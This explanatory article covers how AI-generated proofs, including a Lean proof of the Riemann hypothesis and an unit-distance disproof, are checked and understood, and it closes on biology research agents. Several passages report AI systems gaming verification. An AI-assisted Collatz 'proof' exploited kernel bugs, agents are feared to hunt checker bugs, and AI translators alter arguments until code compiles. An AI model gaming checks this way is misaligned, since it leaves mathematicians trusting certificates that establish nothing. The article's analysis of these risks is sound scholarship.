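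The original proof has 17 million lines, but it does not need that many. Alpöge called the code full of junk. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports this and offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims but does not fully prove any of them, so it is not a complete proof.

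### How a small program can check a huge proof

Since 1976, mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can check by hand. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their computer worked through nearly 2,000 cases, and readers had to trust programs written for this one task. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that also covered the computer's part of the work. Readers could then rely on Coq, a general-purpose proof checker that people were also using for many other proofs.

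Lean, a proof checker, treats a statement as a *type*, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone applies this function to an object and concludes B, Lean only has to confirm that the object is a proof of A. The check requires no information about what A and B mean or why anyone thought of combining them.

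Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, does this checking by testing every step of a formal proof against a fixed set of rules. A longer proof takes more computing time, but the user has to trust the same small program, regardless of where the steps came from. If Claude had made a mistake anywhere in the 17 million lines the result depended on, the kernel should have found an object of the wrong type and rejected it.

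A successful check can still establish less than people think. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena, listing four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI: does the formal statement match what people mean, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the checker sound? The Lean community answered all four for the Riemann proof within about a day.

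### Does the formal statement say what people mean?

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because Lean lets people write false statements, though it should not let them prove one.

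Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would therefore notice this mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, a proof of it would compile, but it would establish only a case that Fermat himself proved in the seventeenth century.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, notes that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it carefully. In ordinary notation it reads:

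if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then Re(*s*) = ½

The second condition excludes the trivial zeros, which have the form −2(*n* + 1). Here *n* can be zero, which gives the first of them, −2. The third condition excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value. Mathlib has to assign one there because Lean requires a value everywhere.

A mathematician can read that line in a minute, but it also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. There is some separate evidence that this definition is right. Maier reports that the proof, combined with an earlier formalisation, also yields Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis:

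*σ*(*n*) < *e*<sup>*γ*</sup> *n* ln ln *n* for every whole number *n* > 5040

Here *σ*(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and *γ* is a constant, about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,880. The inequality does not involve the zeta function, so if Mathlib had defined that function wrongly, the step from the hypothesis to the inequality would probably have failed.

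Other theorems are much harder to check this way because Mathlib does not yet contain the concepts needed to state them. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

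He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would usually be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and should have no proof. But the proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

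Compiling a very large proof can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, but the computer soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

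Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all of Alpöge's files without errors on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records when each of his checks finished. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had obtained the same exported file, a raw version of the proof without the original program code.

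Code that compiles may still prove something other than the statement people have read. Someone dishonest could write a library that replaces the zeta function with a function that is never zero. The claim that every zero has real part ½ would then be true only because there are no zeros. They could also add the conclusion as an axiom, or leave a gap marked "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof.

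A tool called Comparator guards against these tricks. According to Lean's documentation, the user supplies one file with the trusted statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a short file that stated the theorem using only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

Sutherland also checked the Mathlib files used in the proof against the official ones and found them identical byte for byte. The theorems depended on only three axioms, which are standard in Lean and are not about prime numbers. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets them merge objects they have declared equivalent.

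### Is the checker sound?

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's kernel turned out not to be sound in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted Kumar's proof that some number never reaches 1, but the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug.

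In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the bug to definitions in which a type contains another type built from the first. A tree, for example, can be defined as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. In some of these definitions, the kernel dropped a part before checking it, so an object of the wrong type could go unnoticed there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from a falsehood, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" any statement. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after his report.

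Users can also run an independently written second checker, hoping it does not have the same bugs. But nanoda, the main one, also accepted the false disproof, at least in a version that was a week old. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. The fix for nanoda had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its programmer had copied that part of the design.

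Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, is sceptical that second checkers help. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knew of no case where a second checker had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. He would prefer a simpler kernel, with complicated definitions built outside it from a few basic principles.

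Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. Selsam found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This supports using a second checker more strongly than the Collatz case counts against it, because the Collatz proof needed a different bug in each program to get through. Still, people who knew about the bugs could combine them on purpose, so users need up-to-date versions of both programs.

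A more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. It comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that the set theory used in the argument is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz kind in con-leche's code, but not mistakes in the software that turns that code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the original. The same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages' software.

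Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people also feared AI agents would look for bugs to exploit instead of doing the hard work of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. The possibility still mattered for the Riemann proof because, according to Maier, some of its code skipped Lean's usual preliminary checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. The Collatz trick had depended on bypassing the same checks.

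The table shows which checkers had accepted the Riemann proof by the evening of the first day, according to Sutherland.

| Checker | Result on 20 November 2026 (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files by about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Accepted the exported proof at 21:19, after about 3 minutes |
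| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files by about 21:55 |

Some checks needed a second attempt. Lean4lean reached its time limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche could not process the proof because it did not support one kind of definition the proof uses, but the newest version does. No checker rejected any part of the proof.

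On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but Maier reports that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November, as was the last stage of the Comparator test. The gap was small, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately. Rubinstein closed it by running the full Comparator test on the shortened proof, with Lean's kernel and the five other checkers supplied with Lean. All six had accepted the proof by 26 November.

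Lean can also have flaws outside its kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. A bug in how Lean cuts up text caused this, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version used to compile the Riemann proof. A user who trusted only the check marks could have believed the false proof. The checks of the Riemann proof did not depend on those marks, since nanoda is written in Rust and worked from the exported file.

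### What the certificate covers in OpenAI's 722 papers

The Riemann proof was unusually easy to certify in one respect, because people had agreed on the formal statement years earlier and there was no paper to compare with the code. OpenAI did not have these advantages when it released a large collection of new results from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

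Published accounts of the release give several different numbers, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 372 | Problems, or groups of related results, in the release |
| 722 | Papers |
| About 325 (45% of 722) | Papers with some Lean code |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code |
| About 38 | Theorems, among those 290, whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem |
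| 3 | Papers withdrawn the next day |

The first two figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). There are more papers than groups because one result can take several papers, which is probably also why about 325 papers have Lean code but only 290 theorems do. In theoretical computer science, for instance, Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers in 40 groups. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a count of 377 results from *Quanta Magazine*, which may differ from 372 because the results were grouped differently.

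For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not prove the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. When he wrote in November, nobody had yet checked many of the other papers against all four questions, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

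The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. A formal check catches this kind of error. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but it counts only the errors people noticed within a day. OpenAI warns in its description of the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

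Even when the Lean code does prove the main theorem, the written proof may be wrong. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean can change the argument until the code compiles, so the finished code may reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who wants to build on a step in the paper cannot assume that anyone has checked that step.

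Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The result is about all possible texts, so it does not stop a specialist from comparing one particular theorem with its formal version, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Is accepting the proof an appeal to authority?

A sceptic could say that most mathematicians who accept the Riemann proof are relying on authority. They have not followed the argument, and few have run a checker, so they believe the Lean community's statement much as they might believe a professor who said the proof was correct. Those who do run one still have to trust the people who wrote it.

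This is true, but mathematicians already rely on one another in the same way. Few have read every proof their work depends on, and a referee can miss an error. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

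A better reason to trust the independent checkers is that other people can rerun them. Sutherland published the exported proof together with the commands for checking it. With con-leche, the check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took less than four minutes on a machine running 64 processes at once. Rubinstein started again from Alpöge's original archive, on computers at the University of Waterloo, and got the same result. If two checkers disagree, at least one of them has a bug or a missing feature, and programmers can look for the exact line where their results differ, whereas a disagreement between two referees about a long proof can take months to settle.

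The value of this repetition depends on how independent the checkers are. Running the same program a hundred times protects against a faulty computer but not against a bug in the program. Lean4lean shared a bug with Lean's kernel. Claude wrote most of con-leche and much of the Riemann proof, and Lean's own kernel checked con-leche's proof of soundness. Someone worried about these connections can give more weight to nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust.

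All the checkers apply the same logic, so a flaw in it would affect every one of them. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory is consistent when extended with the assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are enormous infinite sets. Bresolin and Mamino prove that the two systems also agree on every statement in a large class that includes all of ordinary arithmetic. Robin's inequality can be written as such a statement. A sceptic who doubted the Riemann proof because of Lean's logic would therefore have to doubt this extended set theory as well.

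## The unit-distance problem: turning a machine's proof into one people understand

The programs that checked the Riemann proof showed that the hypothesis is true, but nobody could learn from them why. By contrast, in May 2026 nine mathematicians studied an earlier AI proof, which an OpenAI model had produced, then rewrote it and published the new version with comments on what they had learned.

The proof answers a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you mark *n* points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart? A row of points spaced 1 unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n* (OpenAI, 2026).

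Erdős got more pairs by choosing a longer distance and then shrinking the grid. On a large grid with whole-number coordinates, most points have 12 others exactly 5 units away, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1, and there are about 6*n* pairs. If you choose the distance √325 instead, most points have 24 others at that distance, which gives about 12*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances that give even more pairs per point, and the number of pairs grows like *n*<sup>1 + *c*/ln ln *n*</sup>, where *c* is a constant. Because *c*/ln ln *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

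Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs one unit apart.

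### How the disproof works

The point (*a*, *b*) in Erdős's grid represents the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In the shrunken grid, you move from a point to one of its partners by adding a number such as (3 + 4*i*)/5, whose length is exactly 1. Erdős found more of these unit steps by using more and more primes in a single number system. The model's proof instead keeps the set of primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems, called *number fields*.

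The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in a space of many dimensions. One can treat this space as *f* separate planes, with each number having a position in every plane. The construction has three steps:

1. Find many unit steps, meaning numbers whose length is 1 in all *f* planes.
2. Take a grid that contains these steps, and keep the points that lie within a fixed distance of a centre in every plane.
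3. Look at the positions of these points in just one plane. No two points land on the same spot, and any two that differ by a unit step are exactly 1 apart.

To count the unit steps, the model chose *t* ordinary primes that each split into *f* matched pairs of factors in the larger field. Taking one factor from each pair gives 2<sup>*tf*</sup> combinations. These fall into at most *H*<sup>*f*</sup> classes, where *H* is a constant, so at least one class contains

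2<sup>*tf*</sup> / *H*<sup>*f*</sup> = (2<sup>*t*</sup>/*H*)<sup>*f*</sup>

combinations or more. Comparing them all with one member of the class gives that many different unit steps. If 2<sup>*t*</sup> is larger than *H*, the number of steps grows exponentially with *f*. The number of points grows at most exponentially too, so the number of partners per point is at least a fixed power of *n*. Suppose, for illustration, that each increase of 1 in *f* doubled the partners and multiplied the points by a million. Each point would then have about *n*<sup>0.05</sup> partners.

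The hard part is finding fields of unlimited size in which the same primes keep splitting and *H* stays fixed. The model used a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 to do this. The theorem implies that certain groups with *d* generators and at most *d*²/4 relations are infinite, and an infinite group of the right kind gives an infinite tower of fields.

### From the model's answer to a readable proof

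OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces the prompt and the model's original answer. An AI system wrote the prompt, which asked for a full proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. Another AI system graded the answer as very likely correct before the company's mathematicians examined it closely. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. They sent a rewritten draft to outside mathematicians. One of them, Daniel Litt, recalls that he was soon convinced.

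*Beyond the Library* (2026) formalises the proof in Lean, taking two earlier theorems as given. It also compares its code with a separate version that relies on the same two theorems.

| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| The model's original answer | About 3 pages |
| OpenAI's edited manuscript, including that answer | 14 pages before the appendix |
| The nine mathematicians' proof | About 4 pages |
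| Lean code from *Beyond the Library* | 14,831 lines |
| The other Lean version | About 33,000 lines |

The model's answer is the shortest version of the proof, but the mathematicians' longer version is easier to follow. The model's answer opens with facts about groups and goes straight into the construction. OpenAI's manuscript and the mathematicians' paper also connect the construction to Erdős's grid and explain why larger number fields might help.

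The mathematicians also simplified the argument. The model used each of its *t* primes once, so it needed many primes. Each prime added relations to the group, and to keep the group infinite the model had to start from a more complicated field, which raised *H*. It then had to show that 2<sup>*t*</sup> grew faster than *H*. Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if it is used *k* times, which gives (*k* + 1)<sup>*f*</sup> combinations. Because *k* can be as large as necessary without changing *H*, the proof no longer needs to compare growth rates. In the published example the prime is 101, and the group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations. The limit is 5²/4, or 6.25, so a reader can check in seconds that the group is infinite.

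Alon and colleagues also traced the main ideas to earlier work. The argument about classes resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objected that the AI-written paper did not credit related ideas properly. OpenAI's manuscript cites Hajir and his co-authors but not Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

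The rewriting also helped explain why people had missed the construction. Sawin showed that the method gives only Erdős's old bound within any one number field, so nothing suggests that a larger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the fields grow, but he found the idea "very scary" because such calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail.

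Timothy Gowers tried to measure a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to rebuild it. His hints for this one were to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and then try larger and larger fields while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin, who suggested the last hint, thought an expert would probably still need more help. Even so, a mathematician can learn more about how to find such a proof from these hints than from the model's three pages.

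### What a proof is for

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a former research mathematician, quotes the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." As an example, Bessis says that one of his own best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, but finding them was hard. Other mathematicians later used those definitions in a 700-page book.

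Goedecke (2026) reports in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that almost 5,000 mathematicians, including 25 Fields Medal winners, have signed a declaration that solving problems is only a means to understanding. But Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that the profession agrees on what it contributes to society.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. In Cohn (2026), *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, he points out that people who lack understanding often ask the wrong question, so a correct answer may not help them. For a discovery to spread, its author has to explain it, and others have to work through it and rebuild it for themselves. The title borrows *technical debt* from programmers, who use it for the work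 that a quick fix in code postpones. An unexplained proof likewise leaves work for whoever tries to understand it. Cohn adds that mathematicians get less credit for this work than for the original discovery.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make the stronger claim that a real solution needs both a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, and an *intelligible* one, which contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas. The philosophers accept that intelligible arguments can fail too. Thurston himself once announced a major theorem without complete proofs, and critics warned that this could block other people's work instead of inspiring it.

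De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because a reader can in principle check every step alone. A Lean proof only partly meets this condition, since readers still have to trust the checker.

When mathematicians know a theorem is true but cannot explain why, it is more useful to ask what they can do with it than whether to call the unreadable argument for it a "proof". The answer to the second question depends partly on how the word is defined.

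Once mathematicians know that a theorem is true, they can stop trying to prove the opposite, which is probably where most of the effort on unit distances had gone. They can also use the theorem as a premise, as thousands of papers do with the Riemann hypothesis, or look for their own proof. Wood believes that the same experts could have found the unit-distance counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that without it they would have had no reason to try. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the approach was within reach, because a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the same central idea in a 22-page draft without internet access.

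The theorem establishes only that some δ exists, and the value in the mathematicians' version was about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Sawin then sharpened every step and raised it to 0.014. He also examined two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to using the method on either. Someone who knew only that Erdős was wrong could not have improved the bound or found these obstacles.

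Cohn's argument therefore holds up well in this case, although the debt was unusually small. The problem was famous, the argument was short, and OpenAI had asked leading experts to study it. Victor Wang, one of those experts, thought people might have been less willing to check a longer proof. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release needed nine experts, the release would require more than 3,300 assignments.

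In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call that release "industrial pollution" because it uses up mathematicians' limited attention. They have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. Proof checkers have weakened this as an account of how to establish that a theorem is true, but it is still a good account of how a theorem becomes useful to other mathematicians.

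### The case for results

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks the public benefit of a result matters more than how researchers reach it. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he imagines cancer researchers refusing a cure found by AI because they valued the experience of doing the experiments. He describes banning AI from mathematics to preserve a familiar kind of work as a form of Luddism.

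This is a strong argument against banning AI, but a weaker one for accepting unexplained theorems. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, but the main users of a theorem in pure mathematics are other mathematicians, who often need the method used to prove it. Juhász's own argument assumes a readable proof that people can study and generalise, so he and Cohn disagree more about whether AI threatens the value of proofs than about what makes a proof valuable.

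AI may also come to write the explanations. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to use it to interpret AI-generated results and develop new forms of exposition. Gowers guesses that it will soon be good at building theories and formulating definitions. Cohn would reply that nobody gains deep understanding by passively absorbing an explanation, however good. That is probably true, but a better explanation could still save readers much of the effort. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) thinks that the need to understand limits how fast a person can do mathematics with AI, but that the work could still go much faster than it does now.

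### What makes AI-written papers hard to read

In August 2026 the computer scientist Henry Yuen read an AI-written proof in his own field, about games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. If the players cannot be sure of winning one game, their chances of winning many games at once fall as the number of games grows. Yuen had proved a slow minimum rate for this decline in 2016, and the new proof showed that the decline is exponential.

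Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was impressed by the result but disappointed by the paper presenting it. The paper explained the routine preparation at length, then in Section 4 introduced the decisive step, a way of lining up the players' quantum states, as if it were obvious. He thought he could perhaps check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it might prove. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found it frustrating, partly because its answers mixed jargon from several fields. There was also a Lean proof, but it did not help him understand the result.

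Yuen's questions are the same ones the nine mathematicians answered about unit distances. His experience doesn't show that all AI-written papers are like this. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, found the unit-distance proof "quite well written up", though people had already used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the version he read.

Mathematicians also use models as critics. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive. Using models this way helps more with finding mistakes than with making a proof clear.

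### How programmers understand code

A mathematician who wants to adapt an unexplained proof is in much the same position as a programmer who has to change code that AI wrote. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey distinguishes technical debt, which is in the code, from *cognitive debt*, which is the loss of people's shared understanding of it. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, lists symptoms such as slower reviews and less confidence in making changes. Willison (2026) quotes her account of a student team that, after seven or eight weeks, could not make even simple changes without breaking something. None of the students could explain the design, which was a larger problem than the messy code they blamed.

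Stan Letovsky studied how programmers understand code in the 1980s. He built a system that recognised familiar patterns in a program and replaced each one with a short reference to a library. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he suggests rewriting AI proofs in the same way. If a proof repeats a 200-line argument ten times, a program could state the argument once, name it and refer to it ten times, reducing 2,000 lines to about 210. He proposes measuring a proof's size against a library of known concepts as one test of how comprehensible it is.

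This should help with long Lean proofs, but a short proof can still lack context. In the unit-distance case, the model's answer was short and used standard concepts, yet it left out the link to Erdős's grid. Some programmers try to get such context by asking a model for two texts. Willison passes on a tip from Nathan Baschez, who has a model write a detailed technical plan for its own use and an essay to build his intuition. Baschez says this works well, but one user's impression is weak evidence, and in the experiment on faulty circuits, language models' explanations did not help learners.

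A tool that writes proofs could follow the same division, with Lean code for the checker and a separate paper for people. The paper should put the decisive step near the beginning, identify which ideas are new, cite sources for the others, and explain why more obvious approaches fail. The model's record of its reasoning may contain some of this information, although it may not be faithful. OpenAI released an abridged record for the unit-distance proof, and Shankar noticed that the model had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, a fact the finished proof doesn't show.

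Developers could test such papers on specialists. One group would get the paper, and a comparable group would get only the formal proof. Both groups would then try to strengthen the theorem or find a problem where the method fails, as Sawin did.

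## AI research agents and the reports they give to biologists

AI programs called *research agents* can now write reports on biologists' data almost unaided. Such a program may generate ideas, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results and prepare a report (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Mathematicians can run a checker on a formal proof they cannot follow, but biologists have no such checker for these reports.

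AlphaFold performs one kind of computation, which its developers chose, whereas a research agent decides what to do next. The biologist with the wheat fungus might give an agent her measurements of which genes are active during infection. The agent might then read papers on related fungi, write a program to compare infected and healthy plants, fix an error, follow up an odd result, and send her a report recommending a gene to delete. This time she would get reasons, but some of them would be code she cannot read.

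### How Kosmos writes a report

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe an agent from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and it works for up to 12 hours in repeated cycles:

1. Kosmos sets up to ten tasks.
2. Copies of two specialised agents carry them out. One kind searches and reads papers. The other writes and runs code in a *notebook*, a file that keeps code together with its output.
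3. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which the developers call a world model.
4. It consults this record to choose the next tasks.

When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. An average run involves 1,500 papers and about 42,000 lines of code across 166 analysis tasks.

The shared record lets Kosmos pursue one objective through some 200 tasks, whereas earlier agents lost track of theirs. It also lets a mistake in one summary influence every later cycle. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Jeannot counts this compounding of errors among the main risks of automated science.

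Every statement in a Kosmos report links to a paper or a code notebook. MYCIN also let doctors ask how it had reached a conclusion, but it answered with a rule in English, whereas a biologist who follows a Kosmos link may have to read code.

### How many of the statements were right

Mitchener's team asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts below for each kind of statement are calculated from the published percentages.

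| Kind of statement | Number judged | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations were accurate least often (11 of 19). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But interpretations are often what a biologist wants most. If the result is that a gene is more active during infection, the interpretation might be that the gene helps the fungus get into the leaf.

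The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, which was a sensible precaution because these could have drawn them towards its conclusions. The audit therefore tested whether the statements were true, but not whether the cited sources supported them. A statement can be true even if the notebook it cites doesn't establish it, and a notebook with no mistakes can still be misinterpreted. The audit also did not test whether an ordinary user, given the report and its links, would notice the one statement in five that was wrong. The experiments with apartment prices give reason to doubt that they would, because people who could see exactly how a model worked were no better at catching its errors.

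### Following a claim about the heart

One of Kosmos's reports concerns fibrosis, or scarring, of the heart muscle. Kosmos received two public datasets, one linking genetic variants to an MRI measurement of the heart and the other linking variants to protein levels in the blood. Its task was to find proteins that cause the scarring and suggest how they do it.

The method, *Mendelian randomisation*, relies on the fact that people inherit their variants by chance. If a variant raises the level of a protein, and people who have it also tend to have less scarring, the protein may be protective. Diet or illness cannot explain the pattern as easily, because neither changes the genes a person was born with. For a single variant, the estimate is

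effect of the protein = variant's effect on the heart measurement / variant's effect on the protein level

A variant that raised the protein by 1 unit and lowered the measurement by 0.23 units would give −0.23. Kosmos reported −0.231 for the protein SOD2 and concluded that SOD2 may reduce scarring. The link leads to notebook r11.

A heart specialist who cannot program can still question this claim. The MRI measurement rises when the heart is scarred, but also when it is swollen, so "fibrosis" may be too specific. She may also know that most earlier evidence about SOD2 comes from mice and concerns what it does inside cells, while these data are measurements of it in blood.

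She could not tell whether the program had matched the variants in the two datasets correctly. The best evidence that it had comes from researchers who analysed the same data themselves. They got −0.258 for SOD2, and 31 of the 32 proteins that passed the threshold were the same in both analyses.

The next notebook, r12, is more troubling. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so one variant might affect SOD2 while its neighbour affects the heart, and the protein would then look protective when it was not. Kosmos tried to test for this but failed. The data file stored many extremely small *p*-values as zero, which led Kosmos to select thousands of variants as the most important. Columns with the same name clashed when it merged two tables, and some of the information the test needed was missing. Kosmos switched to a different method without repairing the test. The new method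 indicated that a single variant affects both SOD2 and the heart, and the researchers' own analysis gave the same result.

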